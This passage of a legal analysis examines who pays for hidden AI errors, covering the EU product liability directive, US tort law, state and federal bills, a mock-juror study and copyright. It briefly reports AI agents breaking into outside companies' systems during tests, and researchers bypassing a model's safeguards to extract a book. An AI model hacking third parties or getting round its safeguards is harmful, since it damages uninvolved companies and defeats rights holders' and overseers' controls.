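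Januschewsky also suggests that people who use software only internally do not become manufacturers. That conclusion is safe for a product bought off the shelf, but less safe for one that a business builds itself. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and first use in the course of business counts as putting the product into service. A hospital that builds its own dosing tool on a provider's model could therefore be liable to its patients as a manufacturer, even though it never sold the tool.

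A deployer can also become a manufacturer by substantially changing someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. Retraining a general writing assistant to recommend doses would probably qualify. But if the provider sells a retraining service and approves this use, the change is within the provider's control, and the provider remains responsible for it.

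Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. An integrator that builds an exempt model into a paid product is liable for the model's defects, and the model's provider does not share that liability. A company that gives a model away to attract paying customers will find the exemption harder to claim, because giving software away can still be a commercial activity.

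### A model that keeps changing

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer's liability depended on the state of a product when it left the factory. Schmidt-Kessel calls this the factory-gate principle. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, and the provider may change it every week.

Under the German bill's explanatory notes, software is a product whether a customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. A provider places a product on the market when it first supplies it for use in the EU in the course of business, with or without charge. For a hosted model, that is most naturally the day the first European customer gets access. It is less clear how an update affects that date. If the patient's assistant went live in 2025 and injured him in 2027, the integrator could argue that the old rules apply and reopen the dispute about whether software is a product. The patient would answer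 that a new model had since replaced the original, so the 2027 version was a new product. That argument is persuasive for a full replacement but doubtful for a minor patch.

Control also determines which defects a manufacturer is liable for. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. It cannot do so if software, an update or a missing safety update caused the defect while the product was under its control, and being able to supply updates is enough to count as control. A provider is therefore liable for an update that breaks a working model. Christiane Wendehorst, another of the Bundestag's experts, considers the definition of control one of the directive's weak points and doubts that it is robust enough for how heavily the German bill relies on it.

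The three-year limit for suing suits hidden failures because it starts only when the patient knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The patient must also sue within ten years of the product's release, or within 25 years if the injury is slow to appear.

### Getting the evidence

In principle, the patient must prove that the assistant was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. He has a screenshot, while the integrator and the provider have the test results, the logs and the model.

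Article 9 lets him ask for that material once he has shown that his claim is plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also order a company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which matters when the raw material is a server log. His request reaches only the companies he has sued, so a patient who sues the integrator alone cannot use Article 9 to reach the provider's test records. That is a good reason to sue both. (A defendant that shows it needs evidence for its defence can ask for the patient's in return.)

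The German government expects about 1,000 such disclosures a year in Germany and estimates that each will take a company 40 minutes and cost about €26. That may be enough time to provide the design file for a simple product such as a kettle, but finding out why a language model wrote "40" could take several engineers weeks.

Countries also differ in what evidence their courts can order companies to produce. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's draft lets courts require a company to compile new documents from existing information. Finland's draft lets courts order only evidence that already exists and rules out fines for companies that refuse.

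If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. But defendants have to disclose only evidence they have. A provider that deletes prompts soon after answering them, as Google has promised its business customers to do, may have no log of the conversation to disclose.

A court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules (possibly including parts of the EU AI Act) or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The second ground is of limited use for failures that look like good work. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind, as too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar.

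Article 10(4) contains the most useful presumption for AI cases. It applies if, even after disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. He could show that his prescription said 4 units, that he entered it correctly, and that the assistant displayed 40, without having to explain what happened inside the model. The defendants could then try to rebut the presumption, for example by proving that he had mistyped the figure.

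Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, so claimants there might need to show only that proof is difficult.

### Faults that nobody could have found

Under the *development-risk defence*, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. This defence is much narrower than it sounds.

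In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so it is irrelevant what the deployer could have found or what the provider actually knew. A provider that could have found the dosing error with a larger test cannot use the defence merely because the clinic had no means of running one. The provider therefore remains responsible for most failures that deployers cannot detect.

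The difficult cases involve a known type of error that occurs unpredictably. The industry knows that language models make up figures, but nobody can predict which prompts will cause it. Courts have faced this problem with other products. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to a company whose mineral water bottle had exploded because of a hairline crack, since the industry knew such cracks occurred even if it could not find every one. An English court took the same approach in 2001 to blood infected with hepatitis C, because the risk was known even though no test could yet detect the virus in an individual bag. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV because no test could have revealed the virus in that donation.

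On the German and English approach, the defence should fail for ordinary hallucinations. A provider might reply that German courts refuse the defence only for manufacturing defects, such as one cracked bottle among many sound ones, and that any defect in its model is a design defect because every customer uses the same model. That argument makes the defence available, but the provider must still show that nobody could have discovered the model's tendency to invent doses. The defence is more likely to succeed for a new kind of failure, such as an unforeseen interaction between two companies' agents. Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer used the defence successfully in Germany.

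The defence is even narrower when the provider hosts the model, because the relevant period includes the time during which the product is under the manufacturer's control. If researchers publish a way in March to reveal the dosing error and the provider leaves the model running unchanged, the provider will struggle to rely on the defence for an injury in June.

Freeman and colleagues list Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden as keeping the defence. Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany excludes it for genetically modified products. Finland has never had it and does not plan to introduce it, so a provider there would be liable even for a fault that nobody could have found.

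Other countries cannot simply copy Finland, because a state that has the defence may now remove it only for particular categories of product, for reasons of public interest and no further than necessary. A government could try to make AI systems one of these categories. Wagner argues that an exception of this kind would be hard to justify, because if the defence is wrong, it is wrong for every product.

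### How the integrator and the provider share the bill

The integrator and the provider are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect his €400,000 from either. The provider can avoid liability if it proves that the integrator's design or instructions caused the defect, for instance if the app dropped a decimal point from the model's correct answer.

Suppose instead that a court attributes 75% of the damage to the model and 25% to the app. National law governs recourse between the provider and the integrator. The German bill divides the loss mainly by how much of it each side caused, unless an agreement or another rule provides otherwise. The provider would then owe €300,000 and the integrator €100,000.

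The contract between the provider and the integrator can change this result. Its liability cap does not bind the patient, but it may bind the integrator. If the integrator pays the provider €50,000 a year and the contract caps liability, including recourse claims, at twelve months' fees, an integrator that has paid the patient €400,000 recovers €50,000 and bears the other €350,000. If the patient collects from the provider instead, the provider can claim €100,000 from the integrator, assuming that the cap protects only the provider. The patient receives the same amount either way, but his choice shifts €250,000 of the loss between the two companies. If a court strikes out the cap, as a German court might, the original shares apply again.

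The directive itself rules out recourse in one case, where a manufacturer builds a small company's software into its product and has agreed by contract not to recover from that company. Large model providers are too big to qualify for this protection. Germany and Slovakia left the rule out of their draft implementing laws, and the German government considers it unnecessary because companies can already agree to such waivers under general contract law.

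### Which countries are ready

Governments have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into force. Hungary adopted its act in December 2025, and Croatia and Lithuania had adopted theirs by August 2026. At that point, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had published bills but not adopted them. The German parliament passed its act on 8 October, and it was published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky.

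Austria will almost certainly be late. Its justice ministry's draft was open for comment until 12 November, and by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament. In June, Faegre Drinker found no significant public progress in several countries, including Belgium, France, Poland and Spain.

Delay in implementing the directive matters because an injured person generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a person who suffers a loss because of the delay may have a claim against the state. Neither protects injured people as well as a national statute would. Januschewsky sensibly advises Austrian software sellers to prepare as if the new rules already applied.

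### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have helped claimants under national negligence law to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Wagner approves of the withdrawal, although it leaves some harm from AI, such as damage to a person's reputation, to national law alone.

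The argument resumed in autumn 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that AI companies should be held responsible for harm just as the charger's manufacturer is. Van Sparrentak wants a new act that also covers testing and development.

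Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation. The Commission has taken a similar position. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, repeatedly described the AI Act as sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. The split does not strictly follow party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir that the MEPs pointing to gaps in the law include Axel Voss, a centre-right German.

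Each side's main argument has a weakness. The new Product Liability Directive already treats AI software much like a phone charger when it injures a person, so van Sparrentak's comparison supports a law the EU has passed. Kokalari's rulebook lets regulators fine a company, but a fine does not compensate anyone.

Van Sparrentak's argument about testing is stronger. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was a company, so it could not have claimed under the Product Liability Directive. A model still under test may not have been placed on the market or put into service in the EU either. A revived AI Liability Directive could make it easier for such a victim to prove fault, but it would do little for Tarnholt, because negligence law in Germany and several other countries seldom compensates pure economic loss, even when fault is easy to prove.

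## American tort law: dividing fault between developer and deployer

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's directive. An injured person sues mainly under state tort law, which judges have built up case by case, and a jury often decides how much of the fault each company bears.

Suppose the patient who injected 40 units of insulin instead of 4 had lived in California and lost $400,000. He could sue the clinic, the integrator and the provider for negligence, and at least the last two for supplying a defective product. Before trial, his lawyers could demand test records and internal emails and question engineers under oath. American courts allow far more of this than most European courts, which helps plaintiffs when the provider holds the evidence of a hidden fault.

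### Carelessness and foreseeability

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and so caused a harm it could have foreseen. The clinic was not careless merely because it missed an undetectable error. The patient might instead argue that the clinic should never have used a language model for dosing, or should have kept the screen from showing doses above a safe limit.

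Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability *P* of the loss multiplied by its size *L*:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose the assistant displays a dangerous dose once in a million uses, and each one causes a $400,000 loss. The expected loss is 40 cents per use. If a nurse could catch every such error at a cost of 20 cents per dose, the clinic would be careless not to have her check. But a reviewer who misses two thirds of the errors, as Biro's physicians did, prevents only about 13 cents of expected loss, and the 20-cent check is no longer worth its cost. The worse people are at catching a model's errors, the harder it is to blame a deployer for not having someone look. (An automatic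 dose limit costs almost nothing, so the clinic would have no such excuse for leaving it out.)

The provider fares much worse under the same formula. A $2 million test that would reveal the error isn't worthwhile for a clinic that handles 50,000 doses a year, with an expected loss of $20,000, but it is for a provider whose model handles ten million, with an expected loss of $4 million. Courts seldom do this calculation, but jurors can follow the reasoning without it.

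Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and the industry has known for years that language models invent figures. This weakens the argument, which providers often make, that nobody could have foreseen the particular error. An injured patient will have more trouble proving carelessness, because he has to identify a test or safeguard that a reasonable provider would have used and show that it would have prevented his injury. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) lists the difficulty of proving fault inside an opaque model among four gaps in current law.

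Pearson's *Whodunit?* goes further and proposes shielding end users of AI from negligence claims unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. Pearson's example is an elderly blogger who innocently posts a damaging story that an AI system made up. The proposal is appealing for private individuals, but clinics covered by it would lose much of their legal incentive to install even a cheap dose limit.

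### Garcia and whether an AI application is a product

Product liability puts less weight on how the manufacturer behaved and more on the product, but a court must first accept that the item at issue is a product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading case on chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son became intensely attached to one of them and killed himself.

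In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. Hilbert notes that most courts have examined individual design features rather than treating a whole chatbot as a product. In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury or appeals court tested Conway's reasoning, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

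Under her distinction between design and ideas, the insulin patient faces much the same problem as in the Austrian horseradish case. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court in California held that the book's contents were not a product. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products. It also suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be a product. A dosing tool is more like a chart than an encyclopedia.

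### Defects in design

In most states, the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This can make a hidden failure easier to prove than in negligence. The patient does not have to explain why the model wrote "40" if the integrator could have sent the prescription to an ordinary calculator or compared each answer with the safe range for the drug. California also lets some claimants win by showing that the product was less safe than its ordinary users expect.

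That route works less well against the provider. The alternative would be another large language model, which might make fewer dosing errors but more errors of some other kind. The patient would need an expert to show that a feasible change in training or testing would have made the model safer overall.

He could also claim a manufacturing defect, as with the cracked water bottle. He would then not have to prove carelessness or an alternative design. The provider will answer, as it might in Germany, that any defect in its model is a design defect. Whether a single bad output can count as the defective item is an open question.

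The clinic usually escapes this kind of liability because courts treat it as providing a service, even when it uses a product. If the fault was undetectable and the clinic took ordinary precautions, the patient may have no claim against the clinic, the only company he dealt with.

### Whether "can make mistakes" is a warning

Manufacturers must also warn of risks that they knew or should have known about. Many AI products carry a disclaimer that the model can make mistakes, and the provider will argue that this warned the patient.

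American courts ask whether a warning conveyed the nature and severity of the danger. In *Pavlik v. Lane Limited* (1998), a young man died after inhaling butane from a can marked "DO NOT BREATHE SPRAY". A federal appeals court refused to rule the warning adequate, because a jury could find that it gave no idea how serious the danger was. A notice that a model can make mistakes is vaguer still. It applies equally to a misspelt name and a fatal dose, and readers cannot tell from it which answers to check.

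How much this matters depends on what the provider knew. If its tests had shown that the model sometimes misplaces the decimal point in insulin doses, the general notice would be a poor substitute for a specific warning. Nearly the same is true if reasonable testing would have revealed the problem. But in most states there is no duty to warn of a danger that nobody could have discovered, so the patient would lose a failure-to-warn claim over such a fault whatever the notice said.

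The notice can still help the provider, because a jury may put part of the fault on a patient or professional who relied on an answer without checking it, particularly if the product also explained how to check. It does not excuse a dangerous design that the manufacturer could reasonably have made safer.

### Sound components and knowledgeable intermediaries

The component rule can also protect a provider that sells through an integrator. As the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* summarises it, the maker of a sound component is not liable merely because another company builds it into a dangerous product. The maker is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in the integration and that integration made the product defective.

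A provider will compare its model to steel, a general material whose buyer decides what to build. This argument is strong if the integrator's software cut the units off the prescription before sending it to the model, but weak if the model received the full prescription and invented the dose. Providers also do more for their customers than a steel mill does, since they host and update the model and sometimes help to adapt it. In *Garcia*, Conway let a component claim against Google proceed because the complaint alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character.AI.

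Under the knowledgeable-intermediary rule, a supplier that cannot easily reach the final user may rely on a company in between to pass on a warning. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about raw asbestos, California's Supreme Court required the supplier to have adequately warned that company or sold to one that already knew of the danger. The supplier must also have actually and reasonably relied on the company to warn users. Anthropic's terms require business customers to warn their own users about factual errors, which would help Anthropic show such reliance.

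Every integrator knows that models hallucinate, so this defence should often succeed for hallucinations in general. But even a sophisticated integrator cannot pass on a warning about a specific fault that only the provider has found.

### Losses that are only financial

Tarnholt would fare little better in California than in Germany. Under the *economic loss rule*, claimants generally cannot recover pure economic loss through negligence or product liability. In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied the rule to businesses near Los Angeles that lost customers when a four-month gas leak drove residents away. The court rejected the businesses' claims even though it assumed the gas company had been negligent.

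Tarnholt's client would therefore sue Tarnholt for breach of contract, and Tarnholt could recover only under its contract with the integrator, up to the cap. Courts make exceptions for some professionals and for people who carelessly supply information to a limited group that will rely on it. The client might use one of these exceptions against Tarnholt, but a model provider that does not know who will read a report is a much less likely target.

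### Mobley and a vendor's liability for hiring decisions

Discrimination law can make a software vendor liable to people it never dealt with, including for lost wages. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday answered that its customers made the hiring decisions.

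In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the rejection of candidates to its software. She dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency. (Hilbert writes that the court held the company liable, but Lin decided only that the case could continue.)

In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which other rejected applicants over 40 could join. Workday said in its filings that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the relevant period. As of early 2026 the case was still pending, and no court had decided whether the software discriminated.

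The ruling makes sense for failures that individual deployers cannot detect. An employer that hires ten people a year cannot tell from its own results whether a tool screens out older applicants, but the vendor can compare results across thousands of employers. It is less clear whether a company that trained the underlying model but did not screen anyone would also count as an agent.

### The statutes in Colorado and California

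Colorado has enacted the most direct rule on how developers and deployers share fault. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor approved on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care.

Section 6-1-1707 requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers, but only in claims under the state's existing discrimination laws. Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $100,000, and the jury puts 70% of the fault on the developer of a ranking tool and 30% on the employer. The developer owes $70,000 and the employer $30,000. The section creates no new joint and several liability, but it preserves whatever existing law permits. A developer owes nothing under the section if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had not intended,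 documented, marketed or agreed to.

The section also limits indemnities. A clause that makes either the employer or the developer pay for the other's part in unlawful discrimination is void. The ban does not protect an employer that used the tool for an unintended purpose, provided the developer had supplied the required documentation. Insurance and other commercial terms remain valid, so a liability cap is probably valid too, unless a court decides that it has the effect of an indemnity. The cap matters less where each company pays only its own share, since neither has to recover the other's share afterwards.

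Providers of general chatbots can largely avoid being covered by the statute. It excludes systems that communicate in ordinary language if nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions and their terms prohibit that use. An employer that ranks applicants with a general chatbot anyway could bear all the fault.

Covered developers must describe the tool's known limitations to deployers and notify them of material updates. They need not look for unknown limitations. The 2024 law that this one replaces would have required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature dropped that duty, as Krieg DeVault explains. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado narrows its AI law but the FTC says that's not enough* (2026) describes the federal pressure behind the change, including an executive order and a lawsuit against the earlier law.

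California's rule is shorter and much broader. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense*, some developers had tried that argument.

The statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets a defendant dispute causation and foreseeability or present evidence that someone else was more at fault, so liability is not automatic. In the insulin case, the provider could not blame the model for acting on its own, but it could argue that nobody had foreseen the error or that the clinic should have limited the dose. The clinic could blame the provider in the same way.

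### Proposals in Congress

No federal statute divides fault for AI errors. The most developed proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed the bill as introduced. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

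The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous products. It would treat a deployer as a developer only if the deployer substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* adds that a deployer could seek dismissal from a case if the developer is available and solvent. For undetectable failures, this would put most of the cost on the developer, but the deployer could remain a defendant if the developer cannot pay.

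The AI LEAD Act would also change contracts between developers and deployers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, terms would be unenforceable if they waived rights or unreasonably limited liability for harm from an AI system. A clause capping liability at one year's fees would likely be challenged, though a court would have to decide what "unreasonably" means.

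Hawley's other bill came out of the summer's hacking incidents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a hearing on 30 September at which Hawley said that AI agents are products and that their makers should pay for reckless design. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm testified that hacking laws could be hard to apply because they require proof of intent, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act by the next day.

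The bill does not go as far as Ohm wanted. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes its tests for liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. A deployer unaware of the danger would therefore usually escape liability, but a developer could not use its own failure to investigate as a defense. Because these tests concern hacking, they would not help someone who lost money because a model invented a figure.

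The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would cover an agent that attacks a stranger's computer, but it may not cover a wrong answer that a deployer passes on to its client.

### Who pays when the deployer is insolvent

Without a federal rule, the patient's recovery can depend on which state's law applies. In a version of the case without the integrator, a jury might assign 60% of the fault to the clinic, 30% to the provider and 10% to the patient, who did not compare the dose with his prescription. The clinic is bankrupt and has no insurance.

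Under *several-only liability*, each defendant pays just its own share. Some states make a defendant jointly liable only if its fault exceeds a threshold, which in Texas is 50%. Others redistribute an insolvent defendant's share among everyone else at fault, usually in proportion, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note. On a $400,000 loss, the results are:

| Rule | Provider pays | Patient bears |
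|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $360,000 | $40,000 |
| Several-only liability | $120,000 | $280,000 |
| Joint liability only above 50% fault | $120,000 | $280,000 |
| Insolvent share redistributed by fault | $300,000 | $100,000 |

California would apply the first rule to the patient's lost earnings and care costs, but the second to compensation for pain and suffering.

Another threshold applies to the patient's fault. Under a *50% bar*, a claimant who bears half the fault or more recovers nothing. If the jury had put 50% on the patient, 30% on the provider and 20% on the clinic, the provider would pay nothing. If the provider's share stayed at 30% but the patient's was 49% and the clinic's 21%, the provider would owe $120,000 under several-only liability and $204,000 under joint and several liability.

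### How mock jurors divided the fault

Nguyen and colleagues tested how people arrive at such percentages. They recruited 199 American adults online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and gave each two of four scenarios. In one, a scammer used a fan's imitation of an influencer's voice to fake a kidnapping. The others involved a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

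Participants first divided fault among the victim, the AI company, the person using the system and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In the last round, participants learned some of the rules on shared liability and used a live calculator that converted their percentages into dollars.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both scenarios, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. Across both scenarios, 97 answers gave it some fault. When the AI system was no longer an option, the company did not take on all of the AI system's share in 71 of those answers (73%). Only the victim's share rose in 23 of the 71, only the user's in 31, and both in 17.

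That figure exaggerates how far people shifted blame away from the company, because it includes those who scaled up everyone's share proportionally. Three participants started with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI system. One gave the AI system's 15 points to the company. Another scaled up the other three shares proportionally, which left the company with 47%. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. Only 26 of 95 answers (27%) gave the company less than proportional scaling would have. No comparison group answered the same question twice, so some of that movement may be noise.

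The shift of blame towards the user is worrying for a deployer. The user in the manuscript scenario was an editor who had given an author's work to an AI system, much as Tarnholt's staff might. Jurors who first blame the machine may then shift some of that blame to a professional in that position.

The liability thresholds had little effect. After participants learned about a threshold rule, 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed the relevant line, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among those who learned only rules without thresholds. Pooling all four rules, the researchers estimated a 3.9-point increase in answers on the side that favoured the victim (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). No single rule had a statistically significant effect. A few participants seemed to adjust their findings to get the result they wanted. One reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as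 before. Another raised the company's fault from 10% to 51% by assuming the company had told the user the data would be safe, which the scenario never mentioned.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that joint and several liability for careless AI companies and users would protect victims without tempting jurors to invent fault. Joint liability would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves. The conclusion about jurors is less certain because the confidence interval for the 51% threshold on joint liability includes an increase of up to 15 points, and real jurors deliberate together after hearing lawyers argue.

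The experiment also treated the model's developer and the company offering it as one defendant, on the ground that companies can settle their shares by contract. It therefore gives no direct evidence of how jurors would divide fault between the provider and the clinic. In the insulin patient's case, a contract would not settle the shares, because a provider that had paid the bankrupt clinic's share could recover little or nothing from the clinic.

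## Infringing outputs and the providers' copyright indemnities

Copyright infringement is the only hidden failure that the large providers routinely promise to pay for. The promise is valuable because deployers are unlikely to recognise a copied passage, and the law seldom excuses them for missing one. But the promise has conditions, and even a careful deployer can unknowingly break some of them.

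### Why a deployer cannot see the copying

Suppose Tarnholt's assistant drafts a section on corrosion, and four of its paragraphs closely follow an engineering handbook that nobody at Tarnholt has read. The paragraphs are accurate and well written, so nobody has a reason to search for a source. A web search would find nothing anyway, because the handbook is behind a paywall. Only the provider could compare the paragraphs with the training data. Copied images are even harder to detect, because a picture contains no phrase to look up.

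Two people who independently write the same sentence do not infringe each other's copyright, but that rule is unlikely to help Tarnholt. If the handbook was in the training data, the copying happened through the model, whether or not anyone at Tarnholt knew the book.

Infringing unknowingly is generally no defence in the United States either. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 per work if the owner registered it in time, and can reduce the award to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. In Germany a publisher can obtain an injunction without proving fault. Damages require at least negligence, but German courts expect businesses to check that they may use a text. In Britain an infringer avoids damages only if it had no reason to believe that the work was in copyright at all, which would be hard to argue for a modern handbook.

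### How often models reproduce what they learned

Long copied passages seem to be rare in ordinary use. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave chatbots everyday writing tasks and looked for stretches of at least 50 characters that also appear online. Such stretches made up as much as 15% of a model's text. This is not an infringement rate, because 50 characters is only eight or nine words and many of the matches are stock phrases that nobody owns. A few answers consisted entirely of text found online, and these worst cases matter more to a deployer.

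Models memorize some works far more than others. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave models short excerpts from books and calculated the chance that each model would continue them word for word. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, but for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. Tarnholt would therefore learn very little about its handbook from an average across books.

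Commercial products have safeguards that a downloaded model lacks, but these do not always work. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four such models the opening of a book and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% of the same Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim, and Grok 3 returned 70.3%, without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 95.8% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. Newer models have since replaced all four, and no consultancy drafts reports this way, so these figures show how much of a book a model can contain but are little guide to how often that text would appear in ordinary use.

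*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that 0.88% to 2.01% of the functions leading models wrote were strikingly similar to existing open-source code. Most models also failed to give the right licence for that code. The test's tasks came from real open-source functions, which probably raised the rate.

There is much less evidence on what output filters catch. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* specifies which filters a customer must switch on but gives no catch rate for them. In an older experiment, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) built a filter that blocked every exact match with the training data, but the model still produced near copies, which suggests a general weakness in output filters. Copyright covers close imitation as well as exact copying, so a rights holder can sue over text that such a filter lets through.

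### Courts on who is responsible

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in reply to simple requests. The court held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover them. It rejected OpenAI's argument that the user who types a request is responsible for the answer, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and ran the service, and the users' short prompts had not dictated the text. The judgment was not final when issued, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

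A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite view of what a model contains. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its copyright claims about training and outputs, partly because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into Britain. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this because the model does not store the photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

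Under the Munich court's reasoning, a deployer that downloads an open model and runs it on its own server may hold unlawful copies before it has generated anything. The London court's reasoning implies that the deployer holds no such copies.

Getty won a small part of its case. Some older versions of Stable Diffusion had produced images with imitations of Getty's watermarks. Smith held Stability, rather than its users, responsible for the trade mark infringement. Most of the providers' indemnities exclude trade mark claims.

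Neither ruling protects a deployer that publishes the output. If Tarnholt prints song lyrics in a client's brochure, it makes and distributes its own copies, and the songwriter can sue Tarnholt even if OpenAI is also liable.

American judges have so far ruled mainly on training. In June 2025 William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in another case brought by authors, where the evidence was that Llama would reproduce no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book.

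Outputs are central to the lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let newspapers pursue a claim that the two companies contributed to users' infringement. In October he let authors argue that ChatGPT's summaries of their novels were too similar to the originals. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures its image generator made of their characters.

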